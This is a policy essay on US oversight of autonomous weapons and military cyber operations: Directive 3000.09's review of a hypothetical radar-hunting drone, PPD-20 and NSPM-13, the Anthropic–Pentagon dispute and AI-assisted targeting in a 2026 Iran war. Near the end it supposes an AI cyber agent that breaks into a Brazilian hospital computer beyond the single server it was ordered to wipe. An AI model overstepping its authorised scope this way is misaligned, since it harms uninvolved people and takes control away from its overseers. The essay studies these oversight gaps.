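| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No | A version in which an operator picks each radar from a video feed |
| Does an operator supervise it while it defends crewed vehicles or staffed bases against sudden or massed attack, by hitting objects and not people? | No, it goes looking for targets | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
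| Does an operator supervise it while it defends uncrewed vehicles, again by hitting objects? | No | A drone that protects a robot boat from other drones |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? | No, it explodes | A Lapwing that jams radars and carries no warhead |

The answer to four of the chart's questions is no for Lapwing, so it goes to senior review. Adding a mode that lets an operator choose the targets would not exempt it, because a weapon with both modes still needs approval. But the service that wants the weapon is usually the first to apply the chart. A conclusion that the weapon is exempt must be documented, and a working group from several Pentagon offices will give advice on request, but the directive does not name a separate official who must confirm the conclusion.

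The first three reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Any one of them can stop the project by withholding approval. The under secretaries are civilians whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, while the vice chairman is a serving officer. The review is civilian control in the ordinary sense, though no elected official takes part.

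They would need to verify that Lapwing ends its search, or prompts an operator for instructions, when its time runs out or it leaves its square. The design has to account for the risk to people near a radar. There must also be a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing Lapwing against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research, and the reviewers look for results rather than the plans they accepted earlier. Tests should have shown how Lapwing performs in realistic conditions and that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly.

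The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole senior review, and any of the four officials may request a waiver in a case of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase or set an end date for waivers, but its separate testing requirements stay in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. It doesn't require Congress's consent, so members who object would have to hold a hearing or write a restriction into a later bill.

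### What the officials approve

The officials approve Lapwing as a type of weapon rather than approving each flight, and they have no part in deciding whether to start or widen a war.

Suppose that in a crisis two years after the Lapwing is fielded, a regional commander sends forty of them along a border at night. The rules of engagement and the commander's orders govern the flights, and the three officials may learn of them only from the news. One Lapwing finds and destroys a radar that also feeds the neighbouring country's nuclear warning network, as the Russian radars do in Laird's Baltic scenario.

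The drone has worked perfectly. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Here somebody did intend to destroy radars of this kind, but not to cause an escalation. The points that officials must verify do not include how an opponent would interpret an attack, although the under secretary for policy could raise it.

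The review criteria also omit quantity. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but buying 40,000 Lapwings instead of 400 changes none of these. A casualty limit on each strike has the same problem, because it doesn't limit total casualties.

The review is useful, but it isn't meant to control how the weapons are used, just as an airliner's safety certificate doesn't determine where the airline may fly. Control over use has to come from rules of engagement, presidential orders and legislation.

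### A record that outsiders cannot check

In 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed the senior review. The results of any later reviews are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever turned a weapon down. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

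The zero in 2019 has several possible explanations. Perhaps the armed forces did not want such weapons or could not make them work. Engineers may have kept a person in charge of picking targets to avoid the review, in which case the directive worked as a deterrent. Or the exemptions may have covered every weapon the military cared about. For example, the navy's Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, has been in service since about 1980 and seems to fit the exemption for defending crewed ships.

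The defence law for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to send the congressional defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Congress should therefore now know more about these decisions than the public does.

### The rewrite that Trump ordered

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops and fields drones in large numbers, had $225 million for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon asked for $55 billion for 2027, about 244 times as much. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, described in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the Republican senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with these weapons at a pace the directive was not designed for. She asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering,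 whether the rules were keeping up. Michael, whose approval such weapons need before development, answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

One of his examples was Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence, which might use interceptors in space to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. It is unclear whether the 2023 rules would exempt such a weapon from having its design reviewed by three officials. The exemption for local defence covers networked weapons that sit far from the base they protect, but applying it to an interceptor above China that protects American cities would stretch the meaning of "local". Either way, a president would not have time to decide anything in those 90 seconds, so somebody would have to settle beforehand what the interceptor may shoot at, including whether it should fire on a rocket that might be carrying a satellite.

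Trump ordered the update the next month. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to revise the directive and required annual reviews after that. The new text should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. That wording would allow the revision either to keep the three officials' veto or to give the decision to regional commanders.

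The same memorandum rescinded Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with the guidance attached to it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Congress endorsed a similar principle in a defence law in December 2024, so the rescission does not by itself turn those steps over to AI.

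The 90 days ran out by the end of September. No revised directive seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. The defence secretary has to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, so some members of Congress might see a new version before the public does.

There is disagreement about what the revision should change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but its targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisions systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

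A yearly review is sensible because the technology changes fast and more than ten years passed between the two versions of the directive. It also lets the executive change the limit every year without a vote.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new four-star command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to spread drones and robots through all the armed forces. He explained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Army Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Owen West, a former energy trader and marine, and Max Strasiser, a senior Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, an interim team that is preparing for the command.

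The team wants to shorten the feedback loop between the soldiers who use a drone and the engineers who modify it. West and Strasiser wrote in an October letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 directive, which doesn't count exercises and experiments as fielding but does count operational use, even of a prototype. On a plain reading, a unit that takes an unreviewed autonomous drone into combat to test it has already fielded it, and the officials should have approved it or the deputy secretary should have signed a waiver. Software changes raise a second difficulty, because if engineers update Lapwing every week, somebody has to judge every week whether the change is substantial enough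 for a new review. Fifty small updates could turn a radar-hunting weapon into something the reviewers never saw, even if no single update was substantial enough to require a new review.

West and Strasiser set their timetable in a memo of 30 November. They plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should start work by 1 October 2027. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

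It is uncertain how much the Pentagon needs Congress to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new combatant command requires authorisation by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Space Command precedent makes the second view more persuasive. Even if the president can create the command this way, the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need a new law.

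### What Congress had done by early December

The natural place for such a law is the yearly defence bill, and the two chambers started from different drafts. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June, more than three months before Hegseth's speech. That draft authorised a command for autonomous systems in order to "encourage the Department to adopt the future of warfare", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The command would have its own budget line and career fields, but less power over buying than Hegseth wants. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

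The House version, which passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, has no such command. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, it would set up a programme to record AI failures across the Pentagon, from development to operations, and to trace and fix their causes. This could be quite useful for controlling autonomous weapons, because a reviewer deciding on next year's Lapwing would learn how this year's had gone wrong. But the programme depends on units reporting their own mistakes.

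*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both bills partly as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version contains many reporting requirements and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Travel restrictions are a small punishment, but Feaver's theory would support them because a legislature can impose them without having monitored every decision.

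On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the bill, partly because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the new command would remain in the bill.

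### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The directive rests on the assumption that the Pentagon decides what an autonomous weapon may do. In 2026 a supplier claimed a say.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It rejected the Pentagon's demand for the right to "all lawful use" and refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

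On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

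The Pentagon has a strong argument based on political control. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress can call the secretary to account, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected. If the president orders something that Congress has not outlawed, a contractor whose product refuses to do it is in effect overruling both the president and Congress. There is also a practical fear that the model might refuse in the middle of an operation, when nobody has time to find another.

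On the other side, Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and a company that declines to sell for one purpose does not stop the government from buying elsewhere or building its own system. The term "all lawful use" also restrains the Pentagon less than it seems to, because American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic was being asked to rely on the main specific check on them, a directive that the Pentagon wrote, could waive or change on its own, and soon had orders to rewrite.

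Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. A federal judge in California ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that this did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The judge also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

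The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the statute applied to a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

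The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, while other federal agencies remain free to use it. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. The majority's reading could apply to many companies besides Anthropic, because nearly every commercial developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would be enough.

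Neither court decided who should set the limits on autonomous weapons. Congress could settle that by law, and a statutory limit would bind the Pentagon and be part of what "lawful" means in every supplier's contract. Without such a law, either appointed officials or a company would set the limit, and the officials have the better democratic claim to do so. The company's refusal was still valuable because the Pentagon's own reviews have never been public, and the refusal brought an argument about autonomous weapons into public.

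To prevent a repeat, NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. An agency head who still needs such a company can grant an exception of up to a year. Notice of these exceptions goes to two of the president's advisers, whereas Congress is notified when the Pentagon waives the review of an autonomous weapon.

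## Delegated authority for American cyber operations

The review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities. Presidents have instead controlled military hacking by deciding who may approve it. In 2012 Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which required the president's approval for operations likely to have serious consequences, after other departments had reviewed them. Donald Trump replaced it in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which allows the president to delegate defined powers to the defence secretary in advance.

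Some of these operations only copy information, while others disrupt or destroy something. Both usually begin with the same kind of secret break-in, so a government that finds software planted by American operators in its power grid can't easily tell whether they came to spy or to prepare an attack.

### What PPD-20 required

PPD-20, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, was secret until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it in 2013. It required the president's specific approval for any operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, significant damage to property, serious economic or diplomatic harm to the United States, and significant retaliation against it. But the head of the department that wanted to run the operation judged whether such consequences were likely, so the Pentagon had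 some influence over which of its plans reached the president.

The United States also had to seek consent from any country where it expected an operation to have effects. It could act without seeking consent in self-defence, as part of a military action the president had approved, or if the president made an exception. When departments disagreed about policy, they could take the dispute from a working group to a committee of deputies and then to cabinet-level officials.

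If there was no time to reach the president, the defence secretary could act against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack and report afterwards. The action had to be non-lethal in purpose and unlikely to have significant consequences. This emergency authority could cover an urgent operation with minor effects inside the United States, which would normally need the president's approval. An operation likely to provoke serious retaliation still needed that approval, however little time was left.

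PPD-20 was more flexible in war, because it did not restrict cyber operations that formed part of a military action the president had already approved. In *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, Paul Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, described an example from Iraq in 2017. American forces disrupted communications at the enemy's main command post, and the enemy moved to backup sites that the Americans had not known about. The move exposed those sites to attack. PPD-20 was still in force at the time and evidently didn't prevent the operation.

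### One operation under both systems

Suppose Russian military hackers rent a server in Uruguay and use it to attack American hospitals. Cyber Command has broken into the server and wants to wipe it. CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops* describes a similar case, in which a harmful Russian server is in a country outside the dispute.

| | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018, original version) |
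|---|---|---|
| Other departments | They examine the plan and can take policy objections to White House committees | They can object, but the Pentagon can overrule the State Department |
| Uruguay | The United States asks for consent, unless it acts in self-defence or the president makes an exception | The State Department mostly can't tell Uruguay |
| Final approval | The president, if significant consequences are likely or the plan needs an exception on consent | The defence secretary, if the plan stays within the delegated limits |

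The hackers work for the Russian military, so retaliation is plausible, and this plan would probably have gone to the president under PPD-20. But under NSPM-13, the president might hear of it only later.

The right-hand column is less certain because NSPM-13 is still secret. According to a description quoted by the legal website Lawfare, the delegated authority covers actions below the "use of force" or a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic impacts. It is unclear whether wiping a server counts as destruction. Ney added that the authority was for "time-sensitive" operations. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon could override the State Department without giving a reason and without the White House knowing.

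NSPM-13 kept a civilian in charge, but it weakened political control, because the elected president no longer had to consider each serious case within the delegated limits. It also meant that whoever approved an operation did not have to handle all of its consequences. If Uruguay found out and protested, American diplomats would have to respond, although they had been unable to stop the operation.

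### Do opportunities vanish while committees meet?

General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, argued in 2018 that the United States should stop waiting for hackers to enter its networks and adopt "persistent engagement", meaning continuous operations against adversaries. The Pentagon's strategy that year adopted a related idea, "defend forward", or disrupting hostile activity at its source, outside American networks. Chesney notes in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that some critics considered the phrase a euphemism for attack.

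A force that operates continuously can't easily wait for a cabinet committee to approve each operation. Cyber Command may have access to the Uruguayan server today and lose it tomorrow if the owner updates the software or the Russians rent another one. Ney said the Pentagon had to approve operations at "warp-speed". John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, wrote in his memoir that he had found the approval process "frozen solid", according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* reports that, a year after the change, a White House official called the new process much quicker.

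Access can indeed be fragile, but getting it often takes much longer than using it. PPD-20 said that an operation could need considerable time and effort if the tools and access for a target did not exist yet. If Cyber Command needs six months to get into a network, the departments can use that time to agree on what it may do there. They might still need to check at the last minute that nothing important has changed, but this is a much smaller task than starting the discussion then.

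The best-known operation under NSPM-13 took place around the midterm elections of November 2018. Cyber Command disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 election. It also sent messages to individual Russian hackers to show that it knew who they were. The election date was known years in advance, so this opportunity was also predictable, and the cabinet could have discussed the plan months before.

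In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Cyber Command disrupted Iranian systems while the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes. The president and his advisers were already working on the crisis, so they could probably have approved the operation under the old rules too.

Both cases are poor tests because the operations that depended most on speed may still be secret. The war in Ukraine may be a better test. A source briefed on the discussions told CyberScoop that Cyber Command had blunted Russian operations there by moving quickly, and that the Pentagon used this success to defend its powers. The source did not give an example in which PPD-20 would have been too slow.

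American operations often have to use private companies' equipment abroad, and CyberScoop reports that the original NSPM-13 slowed some operations by largely preventing the State Department from informing the countries concerned. Even under PPD-20, blocking an attack inside an American network, where a response may be needed within seconds, did not require the president's approval if the network's owner agreed.

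### The 2018 law on secret operations

Some of the delay before 2018 came from a legal dispute that a new approval process could not settle. American law has special rules for covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve them in a written "finding", which must go to the intelligence committees of Congress. Congress introduced the first version of this rule in 1974 so that presidents could no longer claim ignorance. Chesney points out that the rule also gives an administration a selfish reason to reject reckless plans, because the president will have to answer for them.

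"Traditional military activities" are exempt from the covert action law, but government lawyers disagreed for years about whether hacking qualified. Outside war zones, the Pentagon could therefore propose only operations that it was willing to conduct openly, from computers that others could trace to the United States. In 2018 Congress complained that the executive had "squandered years in interagency deliberations" and passed a law declaring that clandestine military cyber operations are traditional military activities.

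The law still requires the president or the defence secretary to authorise each operation, but the authorisation need not be in writing. If the secretary gives it, the president has less personal reason to be careful, because he or she can blame and dismiss the secretary if the operation goes wrong.

Another section of the same law authorises Cyber Command to disrupt cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The president and the defence secretary, or people they have deputised, must first determine that there is an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the United States. Congress also gave some permission in advance, then, although Chesney thinks the executive would claim the power to conduct most cyber operations without that permission.

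### What Congress learns, and when

Since 2017, the defence secretary has had to notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours of a military cyber operation intended to have effects abroad, except in places where American forces are already involved in hostilities. The committees also receive quarterly briefings on offensive and other significant operations.

If Cyber Command wipes the Uruguayan server on Monday morning, the committees should know by Wednesday morning. By then they can't restore the server or undo a Russian response. Their members also can't easily ask voters for support over an operation they may not discuss in public.

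A later rule is probably more useful for political control. Since late 2019 the secretary has had to tell the committees within 15 days when the president delegates a power over military cyber operations. The secretary must also report any operational concept approved under that power, including its objectives and the countries where the activity may take place. One delegation can cover many operations, so the committees may be able to object before most of them happen.

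For much of this period, lawmakers were entitled to hear about individual operations but had not seen NSPM-13, which set out who could approve them. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy* reports that Congress gained access to the memorandum in March 2020. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said this had taken more than 17 months. After reading it, he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks. His opinion carries some weight because he belonged to the opposition, but voters can't examine the checks themselves.

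### The 2022 revision and the rules in late 2026

Joe Biden's administration began reviewing NSPM-13 in early 2022. The State Department wanted more influence, and one of CyberScoop's sources said the dispute was over how much authority the department had to block operations. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, urged Biden not to change the memorandum. SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized* quotes him warning against adding oversight by other agencies "in the midst of the execution phase".

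The Pentagon won most of the argument. By November 2022 a revised text was ready for Biden to sign. It preserved key parts of the Pentagon's authority but required the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well before operations. Other agencies could also object through a documented process for settling disputes. These are good changes if an operation takes months to prepare, because the review can take place during that time and they address Gallagher's complaint about last-minute interference. It is not publicly clear whether Biden signed this version.

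NSPM-13 is probably still in force, perhaps with those changes. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* explains that such directives outlast the president who issued them unless replaced. Katie Sutton, now the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told senators in May 2025 that she would re-evaluate NSPM-13, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that the White House also planned to re-examine it. No replacement seems to have become public.

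A defence secretary with delegated authority can also stop operations quickly. In early 2025, officials said Pete Hegseth had paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, according to KERO's *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia*. The Pentagon then denied there had been a stand-down order. Halting operations against a major adversary is a political decision, but voters could not tell which account was right.

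On 12 August 2026 Trump extended delegation to private business with a memorandum that lets approved American companies break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal networks. According to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026), a Justice Department official and an official chosen by the homeland security secretary must both approve each operation in writing. Each company has to post at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

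The two officials can't approve a "Critical Outcome", an action likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. This threshold leaves out several consequences that PPD-20 reserved for the president, including serious diplomatic harm. If an ordinary ransomware gang had rented the Uruguayan server, a company could now wipe it without approval from the president or the defence secretary. The 48-hour notice to Congress would not seem to apply, because it covers military operations.

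The programme does not allow attacks on groups that belong to a foreign government or work wholly at its direction, according to The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad*. A gang that steals mostly for itself but sometimes works for Russian intelligence could still be a target. The Russian government would probably blame the United States for an attack on such a gang, with some reason, since American officials would have approved the attack.

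### The evidence on escalation

No publicly known cyber operation has started a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not respond with armed force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

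When Trump loosened the rules, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) wrote in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* that fears of escalation might be overblown. Hacking has caused no known war in the eight years since, which supports their view. Cyber operations can even replace more harmful attacks. Chesney thinks the American cyber response to Iran in 2019 de-escalated the situation, though it is hard to know whether missile strikes would otherwise have gone ahead.

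The record is less reassuring than it looks, partly because much of it is secret. A government that discovers an intrusion may retaliate without explaining why, and outsiders would then count the retaliation as an unrelated event. Also, if officials rejected the riskiest plans, the operations they approved would look safe even if hacking in general was dangerous. The clean record under PPD-20 might therefore be evidence that its committees worked, in which case it would be a poor reason to remove them.

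The chance of armed conflict also depends on the number of operations. Suppose 100 operations have taken place and none has led to armed conflict. If each one carried a 3 percent risk, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no conflicts (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the record can't quite rule out a risk that high. At 3 percent, 1,000 operations a year would lead to about 30 armed conflicts a year. The real risk is surely far lower, but the example shows that a clean record over a small number of operations is weak evidence that a much larger number would be safe. Nakasone said in 2023 that the pace of operations in 2020 was "nothing like the pace of 2023", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications.

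Lin thinks escalation is a more serious risk than his colleague Jacquelyn Schneider does, but both want clear limits on what the Pentagon may do on its own authority. Lin argues that most cyber operations have effects too small to need the president's approval, but he would explicitly require it for any operation that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons. This limit is sensible because an adversary that loses contact with its missiles may fear that an attack has begun. American law has no comparable limit, and Chesney notes that no statute even forbids planting malware in another country's electricity grid.

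### When software runs the operation

PPD-20 and the 2018 law assume that somebody can describe an operation before approving it. According to Ney, Pentagon lawyers ask questions such as where the target is, what it is used for, how the operators will get in, and what effects they will cause. An AI agent, meaning a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal, might work out some of the answers only after it has started.

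Suppose Cyber Command gives the Uruguayan job to such an agent. It wipes the server and finds that the hackers keep a second copy of their tools on a hospital's computer in Brazil. Whether the agent is allowed to delete that copy depends on how the defence secretary worded the order. If the order names one server, breaking into the hospital's computer is unauthorised, although no person decided to do it. If the order is to stop the attacks, the agent may be obeying it while breaking into a computer in a country that nobody discussed.

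The requirement to notify Congress has a similar gap. It applies to operations intended to have effects abroad, and nobody planned the effects in Brazil. The Pentagon would also have to decide whether an agent that enters 200 computers in two days has carried out one operation or 200. If it counts them as one operation, a single notice may leave out most of what happened.

Existing rules could cover part of this. Lawyers already review new cyber capabilities before use, and since 2017 the Pentagon has had to report on these reviews to the armed services committees every quarter and notify them within 48 hours of using a reviewed capability. An AI agent would presumably count as a cyber capability. But the lawyers check whether a tool is legal, and a legal tool could still enter the wrong country. An order for an agent would therefore need to list the networks and countries it may enter, the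 effects it may cause and when it must stop. The agent would have to ask a person before exceeding those limits.

AI could also weaken the best argument for consulting other departments, which is that Cyber Command usually needs months to get into a network, so there is time to consult them. If an agent could get in within six hours, diplomats and ministers would not have time to discuss the target from scratch. They could still agree beforehand which types of target and which countries to allow. PPD-20 took a similar approach in 2012 when it directed officials to write decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with similar risks. An agent would then have to recognise which type of target it had reached. This would be difficult if a network that looked like an ordinary telephone exchange also carried orders to nuclear forces.

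## The 2026 war against Iran

The United States has fought a large air campaign with AI-assisted targeting. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, and American staff prepared their target lists with software that reportedly cut hours of work to minutes. The heavy bombing lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. The United States and Iran later signed a memorandum to end the war but resumed fighting, and they had no settlement by early December.

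President Donald Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, started the war. The table shows how much time leaders had at its main turning points.

| Date (2026) | Turning point | Who decided | Time they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Order to attack Iran | Trump, together with Netanyahu | Weeks of preparation, with no Iranian attack to answer |
| 28 February | Iran fires at Israel and at US bases in the region | Iranian commanders, as strikes killed their leaders | Hours |
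| Late March | Threat to bomb power plants, then a delay | Trump | 48 hours, which he set and then extended |
| 7–8 April | Two-week ceasefire | Trump and Iran's new leadership, with Pakistan mediating | About two days after the first draft, under a deadline Trump had set |
| 12–13 April | American naval blockade | Trump | About a day after talks failed, by his own choice |
| 21 April | Ceasefire without an end date | Trump | Two weeks |
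| 17 June | Memorandum to end the war | Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian | Eight weeks |
| 8 July | Return to large-scale strikes | Trump, after Iran attacked three merchant ships | Not public, but he faced no known deadline |
| 26 September | Refusal of Iran's offer of a seven-day ceasefire | Trump | No known deadline |

### Starting the war

In January, the Pentagon began its largest build-up in the region since 2003. American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing Iran's nuclear programme in February, while Netanyahu pressed Trump for a joint strike on Iran's leaders. Trump gave the order to strike at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, during a flight to Texas. The first strikes came a little over nine and a half hours later.

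Trump could have waited another week or month before attacking. Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive, but no Iranian attack was under way, and American intelligence had estimated that Iran would need until 2035 to build missiles that could reach the United States.

Trump had a military reason to act suddenly. Iran's senior officials were still meeting in person because they did not expect an attack, and the opening strikes hit three of their gatherings within half a minute. The strikes that day killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A public debate in Washington would probably have sent the officials into hiding. Trump and Netanyahu therefore kept full control over the start of the war. Congress had not authorised the war, and secrecy rather than a lack of time kept it out of the decision.

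### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Israeli military said it struck another 500. The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* reports nearly 900 joint strikes in the first twelve hours without giving a source. That would be consistent with the day's totals, but the 24-hour figure is safer to use. By 28 March, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported hitting more than 11,000 targets, or about 380 a day.

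The Pentagon has not explained exactly how it used AI. The most detailed public account concerns the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, including checking whether each target served the operation's aims, and that much of this took minutes with Maven. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic's tools also supported the operations, although the government had announced its ban on the company the same day Trump ordered the attack. There is no public evidence that software approved any strike by itself.

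The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, and officials involved in a later Pentagon investigation told the Los Angeles Times that this left staff less time to finalise targets. Speed made sense against leaders, who could scatter, but was less necessary against buildings, which stay in place. If a thorough check of a fixed site takes two hours, 50 analysts working ten hours a day could check 1,000 sites in four days, and the build-up had lasted for weeks.

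No president could have reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, and the public does not know which ones, if any, Trump or Hegseth approved personally. Political leaders therefore lost control over most individual targets because of the speed they had ordered.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iran's foreign ministry said 168 children died, according to Middle East Eye. Airwars recorded victims by name and age and counted more than 100 schoolchildren, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). UN investigators also put the total death toll at more than 150, which seems the safest figure.

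The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that the school got a barrier and its own entrance in 2016. These changes were visible in satellite images, and the school operated openly. Central Command nevertheless worked out the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

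The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. Human Rights Watch's Washington director said in the organisation's *Iran* (2026) that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". A full investigation began that month. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late September the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it and the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the White House rejected this finding.

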